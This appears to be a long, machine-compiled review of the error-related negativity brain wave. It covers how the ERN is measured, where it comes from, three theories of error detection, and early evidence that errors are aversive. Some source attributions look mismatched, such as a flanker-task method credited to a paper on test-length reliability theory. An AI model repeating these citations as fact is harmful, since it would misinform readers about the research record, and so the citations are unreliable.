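# The error-related negativity and whether noticing mistakes requires feeling bad about them

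## What the error-related negativity is and what "feeling bad" can mean

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brief electrical response that the brain produces when a person makes a mistake in a fast task. It appears as a negative shift in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp and peaks about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response. It occurs even when nobody tells the person about the mistake. Researchers first described it around 1990, and some papers call it Ne, for error negativity.

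Psychologists and neuroscientists use the ERN to study error monitoring, the process of detecting one's own errors and using them to stop, correct or adjust behaviour. Since about 2000, many of them have argued that the ERN is partly emotional. On this view, errors are unpleasant, and the unpleasantness helps people correct themselves. To judge that idea, we need to know how laboratories measure the ERN and define more exactly what it would mean for an error to feel bad.

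### A slip in the flanker task

Most ERN experiments use the flanker task, in which a person responds to a central symbol and ignores the symbols around it. *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length* describes a typical version with letters. A small pointer shows for 250 milliseconds where the target will appear, and then a row of five letters appears for 52 milliseconds. The participant presses a button with the right index finger if the middle letter is H and with the left if it is S, and has 700 milliseconds from the start of the row to respond. In half of the 400 trials, all five letters match (HHHHH or SSSSS). In the other half, the outer letters are the ones assigned to the other hand (SSHSS or HHSHH).

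The rule is easy and the letters are legible, so most errors are slips in which the finger moves before the person has finished processing the middle letter. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that error rates on the mismatched rows can exceed 20 percent under modest time pressure. Experimenters often try to control the error rate, because they can't measure an ERN in a participant who makes no errors. In *Exploring Longitudinal Associations Among Error-Related Negativity, Perception of Interpersonal Events*, a study of adolescent girls, participants who got more than 90 percent of a block right saw a message asking them to respond faster.

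Suppose the row is SSHSS and a participant presses with the left finger by mistake. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) cites an experiment that gives a sense of the timing. Wrong responses came 314 milliseconds after the stimulus on average, and correct ones came after 382. Participants who had to correct themselves pressed the right key 179 milliseconds after the wrong one. A thumb muscle takes at least 70 milliseconds, on average, to get from its first electrical activity to a completed key press, so the correction had reached the muscle about 110 milliseconds after the slip. That is too soon for a reaction to anything on the screen, so the information that something had gone wrong must have come from inside the participant.

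Muscle recordings also reveal partial errors. On some trials, the muscle of the wrong hand becomes active, but too weakly to press the key, and the correct response follows. The proportion of errors that a person caught in time is the number of partial errors divided by the number of all wrong-hand activations, partial and complete. Vidal and colleagues report that in healthy adults this proportion fell from 93 percent when the instructions favoured accuracy to 71 percent when they favoured speed. People consciously detect only about a third of their partial errors.

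### What averaging reveals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single error is small compared with the signals from blinks, muscles and other brain activity. Researchers therefore take the stretch of recording around each button press, align the stretches at the moment of the press, and average errors and correct responses separately. Averaging tends to cancel out activity that isn't timed to the press, leaving the activity that recurs at the same moment relative to it.

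Error trials show the ERN, followed by a slower positive shift called the error positivity (Pe), which is more closely linked than the ERN to knowing that one has erred. Correct trials show a smaller dip at about the same time as the ERN, called the correct-response negativity (CRN). A fourth wave, the feedback-related negativity (FRN), follows external feedback about a bad outcome rather than the response itself. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* places it 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

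| Wave | What it follows | Typical timing | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | A wrong response | Peak 50–100 ms after the response | Midline, front and middle of the scalp |
| CRN | A correct response | Same window as the ERN | Similar, though other activity often masks it |
| Pe | A wrong response | 200–500 ms after the response | Middle and back of the scalp |
| FRN | Feedback about a bad outcome | 200–300 ms after the feedback | Front and middle, often slightly further forward than the ERN |

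Early researchers saw no CRN in healthy people and thought the ERN was specific to errors. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2022) explains that larger voltages spreading from elsewhere in the brain had hidden the CRN. It became visible once researchers applied a Laplacian transformation, a calculation that keeps activity local to each electrode and suppresses activity spreading from a distance. Some kind of evaluation therefore seems to accompany every response, and errors usually produce a stronger version of it. This evaluation does not depend on feeling the finger move, since a patient whose nerve disease had cut off the sensory signals from her limbs still produced a normal ERN and a normal CRN.

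### Where the wave comes from

The ERN is usually attributed to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in particular to its dorsal part, which many anatomists now call the midcingulate cortex. This is plausible, but scalp recordings alone cannot establish it. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) explains that one can calculate the voltages on the surface of a head from the currents inside it, but not the reverse, because many different arrangements of currents would produce the same surface pattern. In 1994 researchers showed that a single source in the midcingulate cortex could account for the ERN, but this doesn't rule out other sources.

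Anatomy also makes the source of the error-related negativity hard to locate. About 70 percent of people have an extra groove above the cingulate sulcus, and such folds change the direction of the currents. Signals from two sources active at the same time can also add up or cancel at the scalp. Estimates of the location have therefore varied. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* notes that some place the source in the posterior cingulate cortex, well behind the region usually proposed, including one from a study that combined electrical and magnetic recordings.

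Better evidence comes from epilepsy patients who have had electrodes placed inside the brain to find where their seizures start. After a wrong button press, an error signal appears at about 100 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region above the cingulate cortex that helps prepare movements, and at about 130 milliseconds in the midcingulate cortex. Neurons that fire differently after errors show a larger difference when the locally recorded ERN is larger. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two regions generate the ERN jointly. But Vidal and colleagues argue in their 2022 review that the supplementary motor areas are the main source of the CRN and the early part of the ERN, and that the ACC can contribute only to the later part, by an amount not yet measured.

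A source in or near the midcingulate cortex would not settle whether the ERN is emotional. The midcingulate cortex is more involved in monitoring performance, while the rostral ACC, further forward, is more involved in emotion and in controlling the body's internal state. But the midcingulate cortex also connects to the amygdala and other emotion-related regions, as *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* points out.

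### Turning the wave into a number

To compare people or conditions, researchers reduce the wave to a score. They subtract a baseline, which is the average voltage over a period usually before the response. They then choose one or more electrodes and a time window, and take either the mean voltage in the window or the most negative peak. A reliable score also requires enough errors. *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error‐Related Brain Activity* cites work showing that 6 to 14 are enough in the flanker task. Its own design had 304 trials, on which the researchers expected about 33 errors.

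Many studies then subtract the CRN from the ERN to get a difference score. This can matter a great deal. In *Sex Differences in Anxiety*, the ERN in a sample of anxious young adults averaged −0.91 microvolts in women and −0.07 in men, with no reliable difference. (A "negativity" is a dip relative to the surrounding trace, so its score can be near zero or positive.) The CRN was 2.92 in women and 5.99 in men, which made the difference scores −3.83 and −6.06. That gap came from the correct trials, but someone who saw only the difference scores might conclude that the men's brains responded more strongly to errors.

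The subtraction makes sense if error trials contain everything that correct trials do, plus something extra. But if the ERN and the CRN are one process at two strengths, as Vidal and colleagues think is at least partly the case, the subtraction can hide differences in that process. In their example, the difference score is zero both for patients with schizophrenia, whose two waves are equally large, and for patients with Alzheimer's disease, who show neither wave. In another experiment, asking healthy participants to judge each of their responses enlarged both waves and left the difference unchanged.

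How far do laboratories agree on all these choices? Hardly at all, according to Paul, Paping and Wacker (2026), in *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a systematic review that appeared in October 2026. The reviewers took every third eligible study of adults from 1995 to 2025, 202 in total. Leaving aside two papers that drew on the same project, no two studies processed and scored their data in the same way, and this held even for papers that shared a first or last author. For the scoring steps alone the reviewers counted 179 different combinations, and grouping similar time windows and baselines only brought the number down to 160. The most popular single choices were:

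- the electrode FCz, on the midline slightly forward of the crown (69 percent of studies)
- a baseline 200 milliseconds long (51 percent)
- the mean voltage in the window as the measure of size (44 percent)
- a time window 100 milliseconds long (39 percent)

About 7 percent of the studies did not report their time window.

This is less damning than it may sound, because the procedure can involve a dozen or more decisions, and two careful laboratories will nearly always differ on at least one. Paul and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several common choices gave broadly similar reliability and similar associations with anxiety. The larger worry is that a researcher can try several windows and settle on the one that gives a publishable result. Registering a plan for processing the EEG in advance removes that freedom. Only 13 of 295 eligible studies since 2015 had done so, although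 the share reached 15 percent in 2025.

Samples are also often too small for studying differences between people. Studies that do this now have a median of 115 participants, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3, but typical correlations in research on individual differences are closer to 0.2. The basic finding that errors produce a larger wave than correct responses does not depend on such details, since it recurs across tasks, laboratories and species. Claims that link the size of a person's ERN to anxiety or personality are much more vulnerable to these problems.

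### What changes after an error

Error monitoring helps people correct slips and change how they handle the next trial. Researchers call the changes on the next trial post-error adjustments. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* distinguishes post-error slowing (longer reaction times after an error), post-error improvement in accuracy, and post-error reduction of interference (mismatched symbols slow the person down less than usual).

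Slowing down after an error is the adjustment that studies report most often, but it only partly reflects caution. Errors are rare and surprising, and surprise alone can distract people and delay their next response. In work that Vidal and colleagues describe in their 2020 review, accuracy fell after errors when the next stimulus came quickly and tended to rise when the gap was longer, which suggests a short disruption followed by real caution. Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues (2022), in *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes*, also note that slowing can accompany a decline in accuracy. For this reason, *Improving the study of error monitoring with consideration of behavioral performance measures* recommends accuracy after errors as the more straightforward measure. Evidence that an unpleasant reaction to errors slows people down would therefore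 not show that it improves their performance.

### Three senses of "feeling bad"

A typist who hits the wrong letter and reaches for the backspace key has treated the letter as wrong. Whether she tensed up and whether she minded are separate questions. Researchers who call errors "aversive" or "distressing" may mean any of these three things, so it helps to distinguish them.

**Negative evaluation** means treating an event as bad in processing or behaviour, whether or not the person feels anything. Experimenters can test for it by checking, for instance, whether participants classify unpleasant words faster just after an error, or whether the ERN grows when errors carry larger penalties. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* (van Noordt and Segalowitz, 2012) reviews several studies in which brain responses to errors were larger when mistakes brought punishment or cost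 more money. These results are evidence that the monitoring process is sensitive to value, but they do not show that participants felt worse.

A **defensive response** is a bodily reaction typical of threat. Researchers measure it by sounding a sudden noise after an error and recording how hard the person blinks, or by measuring sweat through the skin's electrical conductance. The blink is the more specific measure, because people also sweat when they are excited or making an effort.

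**Felt distress** is unpleasant experience, and the main evidence for it is what people report. A rating of how a particular error felt is more direct evidence than a questionnaire about general anxiety, since a mistake in a laboratory game may not bother an anxious person.

The ERN alone does not measure any of the three. Treating a large ERN as a sign of distress assumes what is in dispute.

The claim that errors need to feel bad can therefore mean at least three things. It may mean that nobody can monitor errors well without evaluating them negatively, which is nearly true by definition if marking a response for correction counts as treating it as bad. It may mean that monitoring depends on a defensive response in the body. Or it may mean that people must feel at least slight distress to catch their mistakes and do better afterwards. Evidence for any of these must show that error monitoring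 gets worse when the reaction is weaker or missing, not just that the reaction usually accompanies errors.

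## 1990 to 2005: discovery, and theories of error detection without feeling

Psychologists were studying how people catch their own slips decades before two laboratories found the ERN, a brain response to errors, around 1990. Most theorists thought it reflected a calculation, and for the next fifteen years they argued mainly about which one. This debate produced three proposals, each describing a way to detect errors that could work without any unpleasant feeling.

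### How fast people correct themselves

Rabbitt (1966) timed people as they made continuous runs of choices, with four possible responses in one task and ten in two others. When they hit a wrong key and then corrected it, the correcting response was 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than an equivalent correct response. The errors were faster by the same amount. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual, an early observation of what researchers now call post-error slowing.

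If people had to start again from the stimulus after a slip, a correction should take at least as long as an ordinary response. Corrections were faster than that, which suggests that people were already most of the way through choosing the right key when they pressed the wrong one.

Reporting an error is much slower than correcting it. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes a later experiment in which Rabbitt asked young adults to press a separate key whenever they noticed a mistake. When they had a full second before the next stimulus, they reported 79 percent of their errors, taking about 700 milliseconds. When the next stimulus came 150 milliseconds after the error, they reported only 56 percent, even though they had been told to ignore that stimulus. Corrections took about 250 milliseconds on average. In other experiments they often came within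 20 milliseconds of the wrong response, and people made them even when told not to. Nobody timed feelings in this work, but a feeling that took as long to form as a report would come too late to start the correction.

Rabbitt and his colleague Vyas compared choosing a response to a committee vote. Evidence about the stimulus comes in gradually, and sometimes the hand moves on an early count that favours the wrong key. The remaining votes still come in, and the corrected total reveals the mistake. If this is right, people should correct more of their errors when the stimulus stays visible for longer, because more votes can arrive. Rabbitt and Vyas confirmed this prediction experimentally in 1981. All three theories of the ERN draw on their idea, especially the point that the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the finger has moved.

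### Two laboratories find the wave

A few recordings from the 1980s show similar deflections, but a group in Dortmund drew attention to them. Falkenstein, Hohnsbein and colleagues gave a first account in a four-page book chapter, *Effects of errors in choice reaction tasks on the ERP* (1990). They followed it with a journal article, *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991). ERP stands for event-related potential, the general name for averaged brain responses such as the ERN.

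The experiments were about attention. Participants responded with the left or right hand to something they saw or heard. In one condition the stimuli were all of one kind, and in the other, sights and sounds came in random order. The researchers subtracted the average recording for correct trials from the average for errors. This left a large negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp, which they labelled NE, and a slow wave further back that roughly corresponds to today's error positivity (Pe). Both appeared larger when the researchers aligned the recordings to the response instead of the stimulus, as expected of activity tied to responding. They interpreted the two waves as two stages of error processing.

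William Gehring and his colleagues at the University of Illinois found the negative wave independently. They first reported it in 1990, and their full paper, *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, appeared in 1993. They used the flanker task, with payoffs that favoured accuracy in one condition and speed in another. Participants made twice as many errors in a neutral condition as in the accuracy condition, and three times as many in the speed condition. The ERN was largest when participants were trying to be accurate and smallest when they were trying to be fast.

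People corrected roughly 70 percent of their errors. When the ERN was larger, they were more likely to correct the error immediately and had pressed the wrong key less hard. Recordings of motor preparation indicate that corrective activity begins before the ERN or at about the same time, so this relationship does not show that the ERN causes the correction.

Gehring and colleagues explained the effect of accuracy instructions by proposing that the error system responds more strongly when accuracy matters more to the person. This explanation leaves room for emotion, since mistakes that matter more may also be more unpleasant. Researchers later followed up the same idea by raising the stakes with money or social evaluation. But the effect has at least one other explanation, which came from the second theory below.

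### Comparing the intended response with the executed one

In the oldest of the three accounts, the ERN results from a comparison. After the finger starts to move, the brain keeps processing the stimulus and works out the correct response. A monitoring process compares this with the motor system's record of the command it sent, and produces an error signal if the two differ. Both groups that discovered the ERN favoured some version of this account.

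A 1995 experiment by Bernstein, Scheffers and Coles illustrates what the account predicts. Participants had four buttons, one for each of two fingers on each hand, so they could get the hand wrong, the finger wrong or both. If the correct response was the left index finger, pressing with the left middle finger or the right index finger got one feature wrong, and pressing with the right middle finger got both wrong. If the ERN reflects the size of the mismatch, it should be largest when both features are wrong. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reports that it was.

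The account also implies that a person who misreads the letter and then presses the key she meant to press should produce little or no ERN, because her action matches her intention even though it is wrong. Consistent with this, Scheffers and Coles found in 2000 that the size of the ERN varied with people's own judgements of whether they had responded correctly.

Supporters of the comparison theory never agreed on when the brain determines the "intended" response. Falkenstein's group thought the comparison uses the final outcome of the decision, whereas Coles and colleagues thought it uses whatever the response system favours at the moment of action. The ERN's timing hardly varies between conditions, although one might expect it to come later on difficult trials under Falkenstein's version, because a final outcome takes longer to reach when the stimulus is hard.

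The correct-response negativity (CRN) is a bigger problem for the mismatch account, since there is no mismatch when someone presses the right key on purpose. Coles and colleagues suggested that the CRN might reflect a check on the timing of the response, or leftover activity from the stimulus. The second suggestion became less attractive once the Laplacian recordings had shown the CRN more clearly. The account still works if the wave reflects the act of comparing, which happens on every trial, and not just the detection of a difference. But then the size of the wave is no longer a direct sign of whether the brain has found an error.

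### Conflict between rival responses

A second theory drops the comparison. It grew out of brain imaging studies in the late 1990s, which found that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) is also active on correct trials when the stimulus prompts two different responses. Matthew Botvinick, Jonathan Cohen and others proposed that the region monitors conflict, which occurs when responses that a person cannot make together are active at the same time. Botvinick and colleagues built this into a computer model of the flanker task in 2001, and Yeung and colleagues used the model to explain the ERN in 2004.

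The model is small. Six units represent the letters H and S in each of three positions, three units direct attention to the positions, and two units stand for the left and right responses. Each response unit inhibits the other. A further unit measures conflict in the response layer with the formula

**Conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ**

where *a* is the activity of a unit and *w* is the strength of the connection between two units. The connection between the response units is inhibitory, so *w* is negative and the minus sign in front makes the total positive. With only two responses, the formula comes down to multiplying their activities and scaling the result by the strength of the inhibition. A unit whose activity is below zero does not count.

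Suppose that shortly after a slip the wrong response still has an activity of 0.8 and the right one has climbed to 0.6. Their product is 0.48. After a correct response, the right unit might be at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.05, which gives 0.045. Conflict is more than ten times as large after the error, although no part of the system has compared the response with the correct answer. (The numbers are illustrative, and the inhibition scales both products equally.)

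Suppose the middle letter is H and the letters on either side are S. The flanking letters partly activate the S response. Every unit also receives random noise, which sometimes pushes the S unit over its threshold before attention has settled on the middle letter, and the model makes an error. Because the input is still there and attention continues to focus, the H unit then becomes more active while the S unit is still active. In the simulations, the resulting difference in conflict between errors and correct responses peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, about when the ERN peaks. If the H unit then crosses its own threshold, the model corrects itself, as it did after 63 percent of its errors.

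On a correct trial, further processing only strengthens the response already made, so any conflict comes before the key press. This answered an early objection to the theory, that correct responses to mismatched letters should be followed by an ERN-like wave but generally aren't. Yeung and colleagues proposed that the conflict before a correct response produces a different wave, the N2, about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. They tested this on 16 students with a version of the task that used arrows, and the results matched their predictions about how the N2 and the ERN are related.

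The model explained some findings that had seemed to contradict it. Scheffers and Coles had found a larger ERN after errors on matched rows than on mismatched rows, though one would expect mismatched rows to produce the most conflict and so the largest ERN. The simulation also produced a larger ERN on matched rows, because when all the letters agree, continued processing activates the correct response quickly and strongly while the wrong response is still active, and the two conflict.

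Yeung and colleagues also simulated Gehring's accuracy effect. To imitate people trying to be accurate, they raised the threshold for responding from 0.18 to 0.20 and multiplied attention to the middle letter by 1.5. To imitate people in a hurry, they lowered both. They chose these values to match the participants' error rates, not their brain responses. Although the model has no setting for how much an error matters, the simulated ERN still grew with accuracy, because better attention made the correct response build up faster after a slip.

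A larger ERN under accuracy instructions is therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that people minded their errors more. Raising the stakes of a task probably also changes how people pay attention to it, and on this theory attention alone is enough to enlarge the wave. Importance could still affect the real ERN.

Coles and colleagues tested the theory more strictly with muscle recordings. They estimated conflict by multiplying the peak activity in the two hands, then compared errors and correct responses with equal scores. The ERN was still larger for errors. Yeung and colleagues objected that the two peaks occur at different times, so their product does not measure simultaneous activation. When they matched trials in their simulated data the same way, conflict after the response was still much larger for errors. The test therefore seems unable to refute the theory, but the objection also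 shows how hard the theory is to test without a moment-by-moment measure of both responses.

The model cannot explain the CRN, as Yeung and colleagues acknowledge, because it produces essentially no conflict after correct responses, when this wave appears. It also makes the ERN depend heavily on continued processing of the stimulus after the slip, so experiments that cut this processing short with a mask pose a particular challenge to it.

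If the conflict-monitoring theory is right about how people notice slips, the ERN need not be an error detector in the strict sense. Yeung and colleagues showed that it could still be used to detect errors. A rule that classified a response as an error whenever the conflict after it was high enough caught the model's errors about as reliably as people catch their own. Such a rule would not require a bad feeling.

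### A prediction error carried by dopamine

The third theory began with a finding that the mismatch and conflict theories don't easily explain. In a 1997 experiment by Miltner, Braun and Coles, participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and a later signal showed whether they had been close enough. Signals of failure produced the feedback-related negativity (FRN), a wave much like the ERN, whether people saw, heard or felt them. The participants had pressed the button as they intended, and no rival response was active when the signal came, so the wave had to have another cause.

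Holroyd and Coles proposed that the ERN and the FRN are the same signal, sent whenever the brain first discovers that events are going worse than expected. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from reward and punishment. The central quantity is the temporal-difference error, usually written as

**δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)**

Here *V* is the reward expected from a given point onwards, *r* is any reward received at that moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value of δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

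A participant who nearly always gets a certain kind of trial right might expect a value of 0.8 from it. If her finger slips, her expectation falls to 0.1. No reward has arrived yet, so *r* is 0, and with γ set to 1 for simplicity, δ is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. On a harder kind of trial she expects only 0.4, so when the same slip lowers her expectation to 0.1, δ is −0.3. The outcome is equally bad both times, but the error signal is more than twice as large when she expected to do well. Rare errors should therefore produce a larger ERN than common ones.

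The link to the brain comes from recordings in monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. Cells in the midbrain that release dopamine respond when a monkey unexpectedly receives a reward. Once the monkey has learned that a light signals the reward, the cells respond to the light instead of the reward. If the reward then fails to come, their firing drops at the time it was due, and δ behaves the same way. Holroyd and Coles suggested that a slip produces a similar drop in dopamine, which releases cells in the ACC from inhibition and so generates the ERN. In their theory, the ACC then uses the signal to learn which of several competing control systems, each with its own way of choosing actions, should control the task.

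They tested the prediction about rare errors in a flanker task in which one letter was the target on 80 percent of the trials. Participants made errors on nearly 70 percent of the trials that showed the rare target among common letters, and on fewer than 5 percent of those that showed the common target among rare letters. The ERN was larger for the second, rarer kind of error, as the theory predicts. But Yeung and colleagues reproduced the same pattern with their conflict model, which does not include expectations about errors. They only biased the model toward perceiving the common letter and giving the common response. With this bias, activation of the correct response rose quickly after an error on a common target and produced more conflict. The result fits both theories, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

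In a learning experiment, fifteen participants saw pictures one at a time and pressed one of two buttons. A second after each picture appeared, they found out whether they had won or lost a cent. They had to work out the rules by trial and error. For two of the six pictures in each block, one button always won and the other always lost. For another two, the outcome was random. Of the last two, one always won and the other always lost, whatever the participant did. According to the theory, the signal should appear as soon as the participant can tell how the trial will end.

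| Pictures | What revealed the outcome, once learned | Wave after the press | Wave after the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button wins | The press | −6.4 µV | −1.5 µV |
| Random | The feedback | −0.4 µV | −4.1 µV |
| Always win or always lose | The picture | −1.7 µV | −2.6 µV |

The first two rows match the prediction well. As participants learned which button was right within a block, the wave after the press also grew relative to the wave after the feedback. For the random pictures, the response to feedback was larger when the feedback differed from what the same choice had brought last time (−4.3 microvolts) than when it was the same (−3.0).

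The model and the participants differ in the last row. In the simulation, both waves had almost disappeared by the end of a block, because the picture already indicated the outcome. In the participants, they remained at −3.1 microvolts after the press and −1.5 after the feedback. Either the participants' brains kept responding to outcomes they could have predicted, or the participants had learned those pictures less thoroughly than the model had.

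If the ACC uses error signals to adjust behaviour, cells there should link an error to what happens next. In *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009) recorded from 372 cells in this region while two monkeys matched colours to pictures of fruit. More than a fifth of the cells responded both to the outcome of a trial and to the warning signal before the next one. Responses to the warning signal were about a fifth stronger after an error than after a success. The monkeys also made fewer errors after an error (24.2 percent of trials) than after a success (28.7 percent), without becoming reliably slower.

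These recordings are correlational, but Holroyd and Coles also cite a 1998 experiment in which Shima and Tanji temporarily silenced cells in the monkey's cingulate cortex. The animals then failed to switch to a better response after their reward had shrunk. This is fairly direct evidence that the region helps animals change their behaviour after bad outcomes. It is weaker evidence about slips, where the subject already knows the rule and gets no external signal.

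The weakest part of the theory is probably the claim that dopamine generates the wave. This claim is based on the resemblance between δ and the firing of dopamine cells, and on those cells' connections to the ACC. Neither of the two human experiments measured dopamine. Without the claim about dopamine, the mathematics of prediction error would still fit most of the behavioural and electrical findings.

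### The thirteen-laboratory replication

For many years the best-known evidence against the theory came from Holroyd himself, working with Greg Hajcak and others. In their 2005 experiment, 17 participants were shown how many of four doors hid a small prize (one, two or three) and then guessed a door. If the FRN reflects a prediction error, it should depend on the odds. The FRN differed between wins and misses but did not change with the odds, while a later positive wave, the P300, did. This led to a two-stage picture in which the brain first registers whether an outcome is good or bad and only afterwards how surprising it is.

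Paul, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*, repeated the experiment in 13 laboratories in seven countries. The study was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the methods and predictions before the team collected the data. The laboratories tested 370 people, each on 240 trials, with prizes of about four euro cents.

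This time the odds did matter. The difference between misses and wins was 7.6 microvolts when the outcome was likely and 9.7 when it was unlikely. The effect went in the same direction in all 13 laboratories, although only four would have found it significant alone. An experiment with 17 people had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the original result was most likely a false negative. The P300 depended on whether the outcome was good as well as on how surprising it was, so both stages of the two-stage picture look wrong.

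This result supports the reinforcement-learning account, but less strongly than it first appears to. If a win counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the theory gives a δ of −0.75 for a miss when three of the four doors hold a prize, and −0.25 when only one does. For wins, the values are +0.25 and +0.75. The odds should therefore affect misses and wins equally. But when the researchers analysed the two separately, surprising wins produced a voltage 1.25 microvolts more positive than expected wins did, while surprising and expected misses differed by 0.34 microvolts, which was not statistically reliable. The FRN therefore looked more like the absence of a positive response to wins than a response to misses. For this reason, many researchers now call the same difference the reward positivity.

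This asymmetry is less secure than the main result. The team narrowed the planned time window because it often picked up the wrong peak, and with the original window the asymmetry was not significant. One combination of data cleaning and peak scoring reversed it. Scoring by average voltage, which is probably better suited to a wave without a clear peak, supported it. The task also involved no losses. A miss only meant winning nothing, which may have been too mild to register as bad. Van Noordt and Segalowitz review several experiments in which real losses or punishments enlarged the FRN.

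The replication also tested only responses to feedback. It showed that the brain combines value and expectation when it learns how a guess turned out. Extending this result to slips requires assuming that the FRN and the ERN come from the same process, and the door task can't test that assumption because it contains no slips.

### A negative sign and an unpleasant experience

None of the three theories contains a term for feeling. Mismatch is a difference between two representations of an action. Conflict is the product of two units' activity levels, and its size doesn't indicate whether anything is good or bad. Yeung and colleagues' simulated network, which had 11 units and a measure of conflict, corrected most of its slips, and nobody would claim that it felt bad about them. The simulation shows that errors can be detected and corrected without feeling, but not that human brains do it that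 way. By 2004 several researchers were already arguing that the ERN reflects an emotional response to the error.

The reinforcement-learning account comes closest to emotion because δ has a sign. A negative δ marks an event as worse than expected and makes the system less likely to repeat what led to it. That amounts to negative evaluation, the weakest of the three senses of "feeling bad". Equating the drop in δ with the unpleasant feeling of making a mistake would be a further step. Paul and colleagues suggest something similar for rewards, that the FRN may reflect an early stage of "liking", and they label this as speculation. Their participants rated how much attention they had paid to the cues and outcomes, not how the outcomes felt.

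Scientists once widely believed that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward. Holroyd and Coles note that researchers had since rejected this view, partly because Schultz found that a trained monkey's dopamine cells respond to the light that predicts juice and not to the juice itself. If a rise in dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, there is no particular reason to think that a fall feels bad.

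The sign of δ depends on whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, whereas how unpleasant an event is seems to depend at least partly on the event itself. Someone who expects to win ten euros and wins eight has a negative δ but may still be delighted. Someone who has learned that she loses a cent each time a certain picture appears will have a δ near zero at the moment of the loss, but may still dislike every loss. To find out whether slips are also unpleasant, researchers had to measure something besides the wave.

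## 2000 to 2012: evidence that errors are aversive, and how it has held up

In 2000 the psychologists Luu, Collins and Tucker proposed that the ERN reflects an emotional response to a mistake. Part of their case was that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which is usually thought to produce the ERN, is also active during pain, low mood and other distress. This is suggestive at best, because the region can be active for different reasons. Over the next dozen years, researchers looked for more direct signs that errors are unpleasant. They measured people's heartbeats, sweat and blinks, attached larger penalties to some errors than to others, timed how quickly people sorted pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked people how they felt.

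Many of the experiments tested both whether errors provoke a more negative reaction than correct responses do and whether the size of the ERN indicates how negative that reaction is. The results on these two questions were quite different.

### Heart rate and sweating

Heart rate and sweating take seconds to change, so experimenters need a slower task than usual to measure them. Hajcak, McDonald and Simons (2003), in *To err is autonomic*, showed 22 students coloured arrows more than five seconds apart. The students pressed a key according to each arrow's colour and ignored its direction. The screen gave no feedback about errors, so any reaction to an error had to come from their own detection of it.

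Participants got 94 percent of the trials right. Sweat responses weaken with repetition, so the average response over hundreds of correct trials might have looked small for that reason alone. The researchers therefore compared errors with an equal number of equally fast correct responses. The heart slowed more and the palms sweated more after errors than after these correct responses.

The heart also slows and the palms sweat when people turn their attention to something important or unexpected (an orienting response), so neither change is specific to threat. Errors occurred on only about one trial in 17, so they were probably unexpected as well as unwelcome. The analysis used equal numbers of error and correct trials, but errors were still rare during the task.

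The size of the ERN was unrelated to either bodily response, but participants with a larger error positivity (Pe) sweated more after errors. Those who had a larger Pe or sweated more also slowed down more on the next trial. Participants were no more accurate after errors (91.1 percent correct) than after equally fast correct responses (92.6 percent). With about 20 participants, all these correlations are rough estimates.

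In a second experiment, *Error-related psychophysiology and negative affect* (Hajcak, McDonald and Simons, 2004) compared students who reported frequent negative feelings on a general mood questionnaire with students who reported few. The students with more negative feelings had a larger ERN and sweated more after errors, but their Pe was smaller. This suggests that the ERN and the sweat response can go together, although the experiment compared two kinds of people rather than two kinds of error.

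The data also give little support to the idea that everyone sweats after making a mistake. Of the 45 students who made enough errors to analyse, 12 showed no visible skin response after any error or any of the matched correct responses. The recording lasted only three seconds after each response, so it may have missed some slow reactions.

The slowing of the heart after errors has the longer record, which Di Gregorio, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) trace back to 1971 in *Error-related cardiac deceleration*. They review eight studies that recorded the heart and the ERN together, six of which observed the slowing. Some of these results fit poorly with the idea that the heart and the ERN reflect the same thing. In a 2011 experiment by Wessel and colleagues, the heart slowed only after errors that participants noticed. In a 2016 experiment by Pfabigan and colleagues, participants did a flanker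 task in a context that involved either their own (arbitrary) group or another one. The ERN was larger in the own-group context, but the heart slowed more in the other-group context.

These findings show that the body reacts to errors, but not that it treats them as threats. To test that, researchers needed a measure that responds differently to good and bad events.

### Startling people after a mistake

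The startle blink is such a measure. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are looking at something threatening or expecting an electric shock, and more weakly when they are looking at something pleasant. Surprise or alertness alone would not obviously produce the same pattern.

Hajcak and Foti (2008), in *Errors Are Aversive*, used this reflex to test whether errors trigger a defensive state. Thirty-one students did 240 trials of an arrow flanker task. On some trials, a 105-decibel burst of noise came 300 milliseconds after the key press, and electrodes under the left eye recorded the blink. The noise followed half of all errors, half of the correct responses that came right after an error, and 4 percent of the other correct responses.

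The students blinked harder after errors than after either kind of correct response. This increase in startle correlated with the ERN (r = −0.38). Because the ERN is a negative voltage, the negative correlation means that people with a larger ERN tended to have a larger increase. The Pe was unrelated to startle (r = −0.04). Hajcak and Foti concluded that errors prepare the body for defence, and that the ERN predicts how strongly each person reacts.

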